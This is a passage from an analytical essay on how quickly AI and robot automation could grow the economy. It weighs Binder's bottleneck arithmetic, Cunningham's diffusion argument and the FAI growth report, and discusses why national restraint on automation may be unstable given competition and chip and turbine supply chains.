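He also argues that nearly full automation would be enough for a while. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people. That is a little over four doublings, or about four to ten years at his rates. He expects AI to have found a way to automate the last tasks by then.

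The arithmetic is right if one task in 20 means a twentieth of all working time and anybody can learn to do it. If the remaining tasks took a quarter of working time, production could grow only fourfold. The tasks that resist automation may also be the ones that few people can do. If power companies still needed human specialists to join high-voltage cables, training workers from other occupations would take too long. A human step can also slow each project without using much labour. An inspection that takes a month adds a month to every power plant project, no matter how many inspectors there are.

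Binder's argument is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's weak-link simulations. In both, the small amount of work that still requires humans limits how far the boom goes but has much less effect on how it starts.

The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, goes further and argues that a bottleneck by definition means AI can't yet do everything people can. This is true, but it doesn't help forecast when the bottlenecks will disappear. He also answers the objection that new technology takes decades to spread. Suppose AI lets potential output double every year, and each year companies close only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output. Actual output would still more than double in five years, because potential output would by then be 32 times its starting level. The calculation is correct, but potential output can't get that far ahead of actual output when it depends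 on chips and factories, which have to come out of actual output.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* forecasts that AI will speed up science and technology sharply, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude below forecasts of explosive growth. A common objection to explosive forecasts is that new ideas are getting harder to find. That objection doesn't apply to Binder's calculation, which needs no new ideas once the robots exist. Better production methods would make the economy he describes grow even faster.

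### If one country says no

Governments could choose to keep permits slow or ban robots from certain jobs. Binder doubts this would work for long. If one US state refused, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the US refused and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from trying. He made a similar argument to Forethought, saying that competition makes restraint unstable.

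The pressure would be very strong at these growth rates. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including four times as many weapons. Countries would also compete over how much to reinvest. If two equally large countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large as the second after two years.

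Places already attract projects this way on a small scale. Texas offers quicker grid connections, and Shanghai gave Tesla quick permits. A gigawatt data centre or a robot factory can also move to a friendlier state.

Some projects cannot be moved elsewhere, though. A power line from New Mexico to Arizona has to run through both states, and a country that wants cheap electricity for its own factories has to build at least some of the lines at home. Seeing a neighbour build faster may persuade voters to change the rules, but that could easily take years.

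Binder's claim that an automated economy could start almost anywhere also seems too strong. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies lead the world in large gas turbines, and China says it ships 97% of humanoid robots. A small country with no regulations would still need parts from these suppliers, and the governments that control them could refuse to sell. Restraint would therefore be easier than Binder suggests, because only a handful of governments would have to agree, at least until other countries built their own supply chains. But each of those governments would have a great deal to gain by breaking the agreement first.
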